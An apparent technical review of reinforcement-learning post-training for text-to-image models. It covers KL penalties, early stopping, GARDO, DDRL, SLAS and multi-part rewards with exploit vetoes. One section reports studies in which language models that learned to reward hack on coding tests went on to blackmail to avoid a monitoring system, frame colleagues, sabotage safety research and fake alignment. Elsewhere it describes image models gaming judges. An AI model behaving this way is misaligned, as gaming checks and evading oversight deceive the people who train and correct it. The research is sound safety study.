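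A gradient method could therefore pass its peak at a shorter distance than Flow-GRPO, so a KL limit that is safe for Flow-GRPO might be unsafe for a gradient method. *VARD* (2025) reports that earlier gradient methods often collapsed into uniform, low-fidelity images, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it. Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for best-of-N and PPO, so a third method might well need another.

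### A search that can't widen

Zhang and Liu's *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* identifies a difference in how language models and image models explore. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so training can make its choices more varied as well as more certain. Suppose a correct answer has to begin with a word that the model chooses 1% of the time. There is a 79% chance that none of 24 answers will begin with that word. If training spreads the probabilities until the word has a 10% chance, the chance that all 24 answers miss it falls to 8%.

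In Flow-GRPO, the network controls only the mean μ of each denoising step, and the developer fixes the width σ of the noise in advance. The randomness of a step, measured as entropy, is

½ · log(2πe · σ²) for each number in the latent

This expression doesn't contain μ, so training can't change it. The starting noise is also fixed. If every picture for a prompt fails, training can't make the next attempts more random.

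Training can change how varied the images are even though the noise is fixed. It can reduce variety, as in diversity collapse, and in principle the network could also learn to turn small differences in noise into larger differences between images.

The disadvantage may also be smaller in practice than in theory. A language model gets no training signal from a GRPO group with equal scores either, so something else would have to widen its search, such as an explicit bonus for randomness or learning from other prompts. An image model can learn from other prompts too. Zhang and Liu found that Flow-GRPO solved many spatial-relation prompts that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts.

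Developers can also widen the search by changing how images are sampled. *DiffExp* (2025) describes a case in which no sampled picture contained the requested bicycle, so training changed only the style. It proposes making the sampling more varied during training. *FIND* (2024) trains the distribution of the starting noise, which is otherwise fixed. The argument therefore applies to standard Flow-GRPO and similar methods, but not to autoregressive image models, which compute token probabilities as language models do.

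### When learning to cheat spreads

Learning to reward hack can affect language models' behavior well beyond the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks could go on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would generally fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions included hints about these tricks. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 24 steps and repeated the run five times. For comparison, they trained models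 in a version with the loopholes closed.

The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to the programming problems. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to gain more influence. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios that might reveal deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

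The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable there. These models still cheated, but in other situations they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat, so cheating can't be the whole cause of the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that language models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, so learning one strengthens the other.

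Changing the model's stated opinion of reward hacking beforehand didn't have the same effect. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

Experiments differ in how far cheating spreads to other behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to cheat on code showed no misbehaviour on the main test, but a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona. The main experiment by Jose and Stastny covers only one model and one set of tasks.

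#### Could it happen in image models?

No published experiment appears to have tested this on an image generator, with or without written reasoning.

The same effect seems unlikely in a model that only generates images. If Jose and Stastny are right about the cause, the model needs to have learned what cheating means and what other behaviour goes with it. A diffusion model learns how pictures relate to captions, so it has no obvious reason to associate oversaturating a sunset with dishonesty. It also can't lie to a user in conversation or blackmail anyone. A bad visual habit could still spread to other prompts, as when a style learned on one set of animals appears everywhere, but that would be ordinary generalisation.

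The possibility is more realistic for a model that reasons in text before it draws, such as the version of Janus-Pro that Jiang and colleagues trained. It has learned from text, and GRPO trains its written plans along with its images. If writing "six" on a picture wrongly raises the judge's score, training could reinforce a plan that explicitly proposes doing so. Even a small model might be susceptible. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found broad misbehaviour in language models with only half a billion parameters, although those models had trained on harmful text such as bad medical advice and hadn't learned to cheat on a reward.

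In the coding tasks, Jose and Stastny's model received hints about the loopholes and had to write code that plainly avoided solving the problem. An image model, by contrast, usually gets no information about its scorer, and a plan for richer colours looks like an honest attempt to make a better picture.

Researchers could run the experiment fairly simply by training two copies of a reasoning image model, one with a judge that written numbers can fool and one with a judge that ignores writing. They could then ask both copies unrelated questions in text and compare how often each copy deceives or cooperates with harmful requests. A third copy, told during training that writing the number is acceptable, would help show whether any difference comes from the trick itself or from the model associating the trick with cheating.

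## Keeping the model close to where it started

When a reward covers only part of what makes a good picture, training can damage the rest. The base model already draws reasonable light, texture and shapes, so one remedy is to limit how far training moves the model away from it. The standard way to do this is with a KL penalty.

### The penalty at one denoising step

At each step of a random sampler, the policy and the reference model give two bell curves for the next image that differ only in their centres, so the KL divergence has a simple closed form:

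KL = ‖policy's mean − reference's mean‖² / (2 · variance of the added noise)

For two distributions over a single number, the divergence is 0.5 when their centres are one standard deviation apart and 2 when they are two standard deviations apart. The only extra computation is running the reference network on the same noisy image.

In a flow model, the means differ only because the two networks predict different velocities. With t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), the formula that Liu and colleagues derive for Flow-GRPO becomes

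KL = Δ/2 · ( 1/σ + σ · t / (2(1 − t)) )² · ‖v_policy − v_reference‖²

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and a noise level of 0.7, the weight on the squared difference simplifies to about 1.58 · Δ · t/(1 − t). In a ten-step run, it is 0.018 at t = 0.1, 0.16 at t = 0.5 and 1.42 at t = 0.9. The same difference between the networks is thus penalized 81 times as heavily near the end of generation as near the start. Because layout forms early, the penalty limits changes to texture far more than changes to composition.

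Developers ultimately want to limit how far the finished pictures diverge from the reference model's, but this divergence is intractable for the same reason that a picture's probability is. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proves that the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it, so a small sum guarantees that the finished pictures stay close to the reference model's.

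For efficiency, DPOK omits the term in the penalty's gradient that describes how an update changes which noisy images the policy will reach. Without this term, the penalty pushes the networks' predictions closer together on the images the policy has reached, but doesn't directly steer the policy away from images where the predictions differ.

### Setting the strength

Liu and colleagues choose the weight β so that the divergence stays small and nearly constant during training. If the divergence keeps climbing, β is probably too low. If it stays near zero and the reward hardly moves, β is too high.

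The effect of β depends on the scale of the advantages, so a value that works in one setup may fail in another. Suppose the program divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.3, a β of 0.04 has the same effect as a β of 0.012 on the raw rewards. If the deviation is 0.01, the equivalent β is 0.0004. Relative to the raw rewards, the penalty is therefore weakest for groups whose scores barely differ, where noise in the scorer matters most.

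### Early results with and without it

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, with a separate model for each of four prompts. For "a green colored rabbit", they compared training with and without the penalty. Without it, some pictures had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the penalised model scored well on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. This is weak evidence, because it covers one prompt and 50 pictures per model.

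They also trained on larger sets of prompts, with these average scores before and after:

| Training prompts | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 0.22 → 0.55 | 5.39 → 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 → 0.58 | 5.31 → 5.35 |

DPOK can still change a model considerably. For the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After training on this prompt, the model drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

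Black and colleagues then trained a model with DDPO on the same four prompts without a penalty, and it scored higher than DPOK on all of them after 20,000 reward queries. This was the run in which the pictures of four wolves began to degrade within 25,000 queries. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because they trained one model on all four prompts, used their own settings, and took DPOK's scores from its paper, which reports scores from only one point in training.

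*Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) measured the trade-off more directly by comparing each model's samples with the true data distribution. DDPO achieved the highest average reward, but its samples moved far from the data. DPOK had a lower average reward, and its samples stayed closer.

### The Flow-GRPO comparison

Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on three rewards, with and without the penalty. The table gives the score on the training task, then scores for pictures generated from DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a VLM-based measure of distortion, damaged texture and similar flaws.

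| Model | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

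For GenEval, the penalty prevented almost all of the drop in DeQA without lowering the final task score. This is good evidence that the texture survived, but weaker evidence about the objects, because DeQA did no better than chance at spotting artifacts in the test by Hong and colleagues. The penalty also can't correct a mistaken reward. If the text reader mistakes a wrong word for the right one, the picture still earns the points.

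With PickScore as the reward, image quality held up even without the penalty. Liu and colleagues think this is because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly the same image.

They report that the penalty prevents this collapse, but they support the claim with example pictures. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, which used the same base model and reward, a KL penalty restored only about 9% of the DreamSim variety that GRPO had lost. The penalty may need careful tuning to protect variety, or the examples may make it look more effective than it is.

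### Early stopping

Early stopping needs no reference model. The developer saves checkpoints during training, generates images from each with the same prompts and seeds, and keeps the last checkpoint before the images deteriorate. A second scorer can help narrow the search, though it may share the reward's biases.

The main drawback of stopping early is that the same checkpoint has to be used for every prompt. Stopping the DDPO run early enough for the wolves would have prevented any further improvement on the rabbit.

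Black and colleagues selected checkpoints by hand partly because Gao and colleagues had likened the KL penalty in language models to early stopping. Liu and colleagues dispute the comparison for image models. In their learning curves, training with a suitable penalty takes longer than training without one but reaches the same reward with better images.

The two findings may not conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance from the starting model, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same training reward. Liu and colleagues' rewards for counting and lettering also ignore most of the picture, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxy, used in language experiments, stood for the overall quality of an answer.

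This difference suggests why the penalty could do more than early stopping. When a reward measures only the count, colour and texture can drift for as long as training continues. Stopping early limits the drift but also keeps the model from learning to count better. A penalty can pull colour and texture back at every update while the counting improves. It should help less when the reward covers the whole look of a picture, because useful changes are harder to separate from exploits. The PickScore results fit this explanation, since the penalty barely changed most of the scores.

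The data show only that, for one model and two rule-based rewards, the model can score high while keeping nearly all its image quality, and that it loses that quality when trained to the end without a penalty. The final scores don't show how good the unpenalised model's pictures were when it first reached 0.95 on GenEval. If they were still good, stopping there would have worked just as well and taken less time. Plotting quality against both reward and KL distance throughout the two runs would show whether they were.

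### An outdated reference

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not prevent reward hacking on every prompt and that it slows training. *GARDO* argues that the problem worsens over time, because the policy has to move further from the frozen reference model as it improves, and the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward. The reference model's tendencies also persist, because a policy that optimally balances reward and penalty keeps the reference model's relative odds between pictures with equal rewards.

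GARDO therefore applies the penalty only to pictures with a suspicious reward. It calculates the share of the batch that each picture beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The difference is the picture's uncertainty. Suppose a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it probably gets the penalty. A sign that beats 95% on lettering and 85% on both other scorers has an uncertainty of 0.10, so it probably doesn't.

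At first, the penalty applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. A separate bonus favours good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

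The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is the fairest of the quality measures that *GARDO* reports there, because neither the reward nor the uncertainty calculation uses it.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
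| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as GRPO without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score, and it might have caught up on GenEval with more training. The results therefore support GARDO as a way to save time, but they don't show that it would still lead after longer runs.

Replacing the reference model also weakens the original protection. GARDO replaces it about 20 times or more over 2,000 steps, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit its total distance from the base model. On the lettering task, extending GARDO's training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. The main results don't separate the effect of selecting pictures from that of updating the reference model.

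A counting test offers some support for the claim that the penalty hinders exploration. The models trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then had to draw ten or eleven:

| Method | One to nine objects | Ten | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
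| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty held the model back. With the weaker one, the model did about as well on the new counts as with no penalty, although it had learned less about the counts it trained on. Much of the problem may therefore come from setting β too high.

GARDO also works with DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, it scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for an ordinary penalty. Variety was still a third lower than the base model's.

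### Images the reference model has never seen

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*. Training measures the penalty on the policy's own noisy images. As training increases the reward, these images can become unlike anything in the reference model's training data, and the reference model's predictions for them become unreliable. The policy and the reference model may predict nearly the same velocity for such an image, which makes the penalty small even though both predictions are poor. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change in the picture.

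In a test on Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video model, with a β of 0.1, the KL divergence stabilised by the middle of training, but noise textures still appeared in the videos later. A flat KL curve is therefore not enough to show that the output is sound.

Their method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with the ordinary diffusion loss on a fixed set of data. For each prompt, the program takes a matching picture or video from the data and generates a group of new samples. It then minimises

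loss = ‖predicted noise − true noise‖² on the data − A · log p(step taken by the policy)

A is the usual group-relative advantage divided by β, so a smaller β gives the reward more weight. The first term corresponds to a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the policy. It grows when the policy gets worse at denoising the data, regardless of what the policy's own samples look like. The data can be real, or the base model can generate it in advance. Training doesn't need a copy of the reference model, which saves memory.

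ReFL, the gradient method of Xu and colleagues, had already combined a reward with continued pretraining. Ye and colleagues add a proof that the best policy under their objective is the data distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β), the same form as with the ordinary penalty. Reversing the KL divergence alone would give a different optimum, so the proof also relies on a transformation of the reward. Their practical algorithm omits that transformation, so the evidence for the algorithm is mainly experimental.

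Those experiments used over a million GPU hours and ten thousand blind human votes. In one comparison, DDRL's videos won 32% of votes against the base model's and lost 16%, with the rest tied. Videos from the DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO runs won 4% to 8% of votes against the base model's and lost 32% to 84%.

The main results cover eight settings, which combine two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two rewards, and generation from either text or a starting image. In all eight, voters preferred DDRL to the base model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, by margins of 3 to 23 percentage points. DanceGRPO had a higher reward than DDRL in five of the eight, so higher reward alone does not explain why voters preferred DDRL.

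The evidence for still images is narrower. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a lettering reward and found that existing methods produced oversimplified pictures that lost the base model's realism. Video can fail in more ways than still images, such as through jitter, so the margins may not carry over to images.

DDRL may also make a separate round of supervised training unnecessary. NVIDIA reports on its project page that running DDRL directly on the pretrained model gave a similar reward and a diffusion loss of 0.119, compared with 0.121 when supervised training came first. However, DDRL pulls the model towards whatever data it is given, so a collection of mediocre pictures could hold back a model that already produces better ones.

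### Changing the advantages

Developers can also reduce the updates that push the policy away from the base model, for example by dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *GARDO* tested training without this division or a penalty. On the GenEval task, the change barely lowered the task score, from 0.95 to 0.94, but it wasn't enough by itself, because HPSv3 rose only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the base model's 9.70.

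*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* goes further. Its method, SLAS, takes each score's difference from the group mean, d, and uses

advantage = sign(d) · |d|^(1 + γ)

It then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the updates at a manageable size. Suppose one group has scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39, and another has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Standard GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, so both groups get the same advantages. Without that division, the first group's advantages are 10 times as large as the second's. With a γ of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, they are about 32 times as large.

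The reward in these experiments combined HPSv2.1 and CLIP. On FLUX.1 Dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while SLAS raised it to 0.67. SLAS still lowered the counting score from 0.74 to 0.64. On the long prompts of UniGenBench++, a broader test of prompt following, it lowered the overall score from 69.2 to 68.3, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 65.7. These comparisons change the exponent and the normalisation together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

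SLAS assumes that large advantages are more trustworthy than small ones. This is reasonable when the scorer's errors are random noise, but a successful exploit can produce the largest advantage in its group. If a picture gets a high score from a judge because it includes a written number, SLAS reinforces it even more strongly relative to the others. The win rates in *Pref-GRPO* limit the credit for an outlier rather than amplifying it. SLAS therefore suits a noisy scorer better than one with a known loophole.

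### Choosing a safeguard

For a rule-based reward such as counting or lettering, the ordinary KL penalty is the best starting point. Flow-GRPO's β of 0.04 is a reasonable first value, provided the advantages have a similar scale and there is time for a longer run. If learning stalls, lowering it to 0.01 is worth trying before anything more complicated. GARDO justifies the extra work when training time is the main constraint and two other scorers are available to flag suspicious pictures.

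For a short training run with a preference model as the reward, frequent checkpoints and early stopping may be enough, though a weak penalty could help preserve variety. Scaling down the LoRA weights after training, as Clark and colleagues did, is another option that takes little compute. For a long run, DDRL has the strongest evidence from human evaluations, though most of it comes from video. It suits teams that have good training data or can generate it from the base model.

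When many groups have nearly equal scores, a team should stop dividing by each group's standard deviation and then retune β, because the scale of the advantages will change. The papers on GARDO, DDRL and SLAS don't compare these methods with one another, so a team choosing between them should run a small trial on its own reward. With any method, it should keep inspecting pictures from successive checkpoints, since the reward and the KL divergence can both look fine while the pictures get worse.

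## Building a reward that is harder to exploit

Penalties and early stopping limit how far a model can follow a flawed reward, but they don't fix it. Developers can also try to build a better reward, usually starting by combining several scorers. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes training an image model with Flow-GRPO on one reward for how good the image looks and another for how well it matches the prompt.

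Adding a second scorer often helps only partly. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the colours were still too strong. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP, which reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it. On UniGenBench, their benchmark for following prompts, the model scored 61.3 before training and 58.8 after training on HPSv2 alone. Training on the sum gave 61.8, only slightly above the untrained model.

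### Why adding scores isn't enough

Scorers use different scales. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) reports a Flow-GRPO run on PickScore that raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.314. In a plain sum of the two, PickScore would account for 97% of the increase.

Adjusting the scorers' weights doesn't always restore the balance between them. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four equally weighted scorers, HPS, CLIP, ICT and HP. Its pictures beat the base model's 83% of the time on HPS, but only 47% to 52% of the time on the other three. When ICT and HP counted four times as much as HPS and CLIP, the win rate on HPS was still 80%, far above the rest.

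The order in which rewards are added and normalised also matters. Suppose a group contains two pictures, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and the first picture scores 0 on both. If the second scores 1 on only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises the totals, which gives advantages of −1 and 1 in either case, so the second picture gets no larger advantage for scoring 1 on both rewards. *GDPO* (2026), a method for language models, normalises each reward separately before adding them. The advantages are then −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second, before a final rescaling over the whole batch.

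Weighting or normalising scores cannot supply information that all the scorers lack. In language-model research, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

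Averaging scorers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. HPS, the object detector and the prompt-matching judge that Hong and colleagues tested are all poor at spotting broken objects, so a sum of the three would be too. ArtifactReward helped because it measured something the other three did not.

### Comparing pictures in pairs

Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO rewards each picture by its win rate in direct comparisons instead of scoring it separately. The VLM judge UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of pictures in a group. In a group of eight, a picture that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

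| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates calculated from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Wang and colleagues consider the switch to relative comparison the key to stable training. This switch weakened the drift towards dark pictures, but it accounts for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead over ordinary UnifiedReward training on UniGenBench. The rest came with the pairwise judge, which also writes out its reasoning before choosing. The gain on GenEval was smaller, perhaps because the training prompts came from the same pipeline as the UniGenBench prompts.

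The method tolerates some noise in the judge's decisions. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of them, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. Judging adds a modest amount of time for small groups. With eight pictures per prompt, it took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for separate scores. With 16 pictures, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5.

However, an image that wins every comparison by exploiting the judge's errors still earns a full reward. Random reversals don't test for this, since an exploit depends on systematic errors.

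### Avoiding trade-offs between rewards

In a weighted sum, a large gain on one score can make up for a loss on another. Pareto methods try to avoid this. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of pictures that no other picture dominates.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POCA*, applied this idea to lettering. Their three rewards were for correct text, match with the prompt and looks, and they found conflicts between rewards in 50 of 100 training samples. POCA trains on the pictures that nothing in the group dominates and on those that dominate nothing. All others get an advantage of zero. For example, take three pictures with these scores:

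| Picture | Text | Match | Looks | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Becomes more likely |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Becomes less likely |

The filter can't remove every conflict. A picture that has the best lettering in its group but looks the worst dominates no other picture and isn't dominated by any, so it meets both conditions.

The filter's measured benefit was small. The model spelled 72.5% of texts entirely correctly with an equal-weight sum and 73.8% with the filter. This rose to 76.5% when training also moved from easy prompts to hard ones, so about two thirds of the total gain came from the order of the prompts. The looks score was slightly lower than with the sum.

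Ba and colleagues give each prompt its own targets. They generate 50 pictures for a prompt, score them, and keep the scores on the frontier. Training then moves the scores of new pictures towards these targets, matching pictures to targets so that the total distance is small. They also use a VLM to check for known failures, and remove any scorer if the damage it typically causes appears. ICT and HP remained after this step, and during training they collected new targets from the model's own best pictures.

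The finished model beat the base model on both ICT and HP 48% of the time. The model trained on HP alone did so 36% of the time, and those trained on weighted sums did so at most 30% of the time. Ten annotators preferred the finished model's pictures to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, to those from a weighted sum in 80%, and to those from the model trained on HP alone in 61%. The smaller preference over the HP-only model suggests that choosing a good scorer accounts for part of the benefit.

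### Using the model's own confidence

SOLACE, the method of Kim and Cho, needs no outside scorer. The program mixes fresh noise into a finished latent, and the model has to predict that noise. The smaller the error, the higher the reward:

reward = average over noise levels of −log(squared error)

The program tests each picture with eight noise patterns, and halving the error in predicting the noise adds 0.69 to the reward. Kim and Cho reason that pretraining has taught the model what real pictures for a prompt look like, so noise should be easier to predict in a picture that fits the prompt. Intuitor, an earlier method for language models, similarly uses the model's certainty about its own answers as a reward.

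On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SOLACE raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Preference scores barely changed, although participants in a 40-person study preferred the new pictures for both realism and match with the prompt.

Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to a model already trained on PickScore. That training had lowered the model's GenEval score to 0.54, and SOLACE raised it to 0.77. PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, which they describe as a mild drop. However, the model had scored 22.34 before the PickScore training, so two thirds of the earlier gain was lost. The resulting model could still be better, but part of the GenEval improvement may come from undoing the PickScore training.

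The model can also exploit this reward by generating images without texture, which raises its confidence because noise is easy to predict on a blank surface. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent this. Kim and Cho also had to restrict training to the last 60% of the denoising steps and keep classifier-free guidance on while generating images. Rewarding confidence also doesn't protect against mistakes that the model makes confidently.

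### Combining preferences with checklists

Arena runs a public leaderboard for image models, where visitors choose between two pictures without knowing which models generated them. The company combined several kinds of feedback in one reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues used this reward to train FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 with DiffusionNFT, a method that learns from both good and bad pictures.

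The first part of the reward is a Bradley–Terry preference model, which the Arena team trained on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 image models. It is a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, with an added scoring layer. During training, the team slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images and added faint noise, to make the scores less sensitive to such details.

When FLUX.2 was trained on this score alone, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. They followed the prompt less and less well, though they still looked at least as good as the base model's.

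The second part therefore checks whether the picture contains what the user requested. Before training, a language model turned each of 10,000 real user prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions. One prompt describes a colouring page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls and other charms. Its questions cover whether there is a mandala, whether it is symmetrical, whether there are skulls, and whether they are tiny. If the picture has no skulls, the question about their size automatically counts as a "no". A VLM answers the remaining questions, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

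Researchers had already used such checklists, called rubrics, to train language models on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. The Arena team cites *Rubrics as Rewards*, which extended reinforcement learning to such tasks, and AutoRule, which extracts rules from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

A checklist of requested content can encourage the model to add more than the prompt describes. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preferences and the checklist, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a solid toy is easier for the judge to recognise.

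The third part is a second checklist, which covers what should be absent, such as unrequested objects or a background that the user excluded. These constraints don't suit every prompt, since scenery is a reasonable addition to "cat in red moccasins" but not to a spaceship "with no background". A language model sorted the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and the constraints apply only to the 31% it labelled strict. When two of the researchers judged 400 prompts themselves, they disagreed with the model on 20 of the 120 it had labelled strict.

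The program normalises the three scores separately, as in *GDPO*, but over the whole batch, and then adds them with equal weights.

### Vetoing known exploits

After a first round of training, the Arena team examined 205 failures of the new FLUX.2 and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

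The team built a detector for each exploit, using the same VLM that answers the checklists. One question about a single picture is enough to find garbled text. Photorealism is a matter of degree, so the second detector compares the new picture with the frozen base model's picture for the same prompt, presenting the pair in both orders. This detector is used only when the prompt rules out a photographic style.

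A detected exploit vetoes any positive preference score:

| Preference score | Exploit found | Score after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | No | +1.5 |
| +1.5 | Yes | 0 |
| −0.4 | No | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | Yes | −0.4 |

Suppose a picture with garbled text has a preference score of +1.5, a clean one has +0.6, and both score +0.5 on the first checklist. Without the veto, their totals are 2.0 and 1.1, so training favours the garbled picture. The veto lowers the garbled picture's total to 0.5 and leaves the clean one at 1.1, so the clean picture scores higher.

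The veto gives the model no reward for avoiding an exploit. The more obvious approach, adding the detector's result as another reward, gives the model a new target to exploit. For example, a model could earn the text detector's reward by leaving out all lettering, even on a sign that should have some.

Normalisation could make the problem worse. If 1% of pictures contain an exploit and the program normalises the detector's result like the other scores, each clean picture gets about +0.1 and each exploiting picture about −10. If the detector wrongly flagged a clean picture, that penalty would outweigh everything else in the picture's reward.

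In the experiments, using the detectors as vetoes worked better than adding them to the reward. With Arena's preference model, FLUX.2 beat its base model in 63% of comparisons after training with vetoes, and in 53% after training with the detectors as an added reward. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 57% and 42%. A second VLM judge, GPT-5.4, also favoured the veto in both cases.

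Checking whether a detector suits the prompt also mattered. Without this check, the 63% fell to 56%, though with PickScore the check made almost no difference.

### What each part added

The table shows how often the trained model beat its base model on 1,000 user prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. A result of 50% means no overall change.

| Training reward | FLUX.2, Arena's preference model | FLUX.2, PickScore | Ideogram 4, Arena's preference model |
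|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 51% | 46% | 27% |
| Plus the checklist of requested content | 59% | 58% | 40% |
| Plus constraints on all prompts | 60% | 52% | – |
| Plus constraints on strict prompts only | 64% | 58% | 55% |
| Plus vetoes | 63% | 57% | – |
| Average of the models in the last two rows | 66% | 63% | – |

The checklist of requested content made the largest difference on FLUX.2, but training on it alone gave only 37%, with washed-out detail and missing styles. A recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which sums weighted scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP and includes stages for counting and lettering, did even worse at 29%. A poor reward can evidently do a lot of damage to a strong base model.

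The effect is clearest on Ideogram 4. Every run on this model included a reward for correct lettering, but when preferences were the only other reward, the trained model lost almost three quarters of comparisons. With Arena's preference model, only the version with constraints on strict prompts beat the base model according to Gemini. The version without constraints won 40% of comparisons judged by Gemini but 58% of those judged by GPT-5.4. With PickScore, the version without constraints already won 52% according to Gemini, and adding constraints raised this only to 54%, so it is uncertain how much the constraints help.

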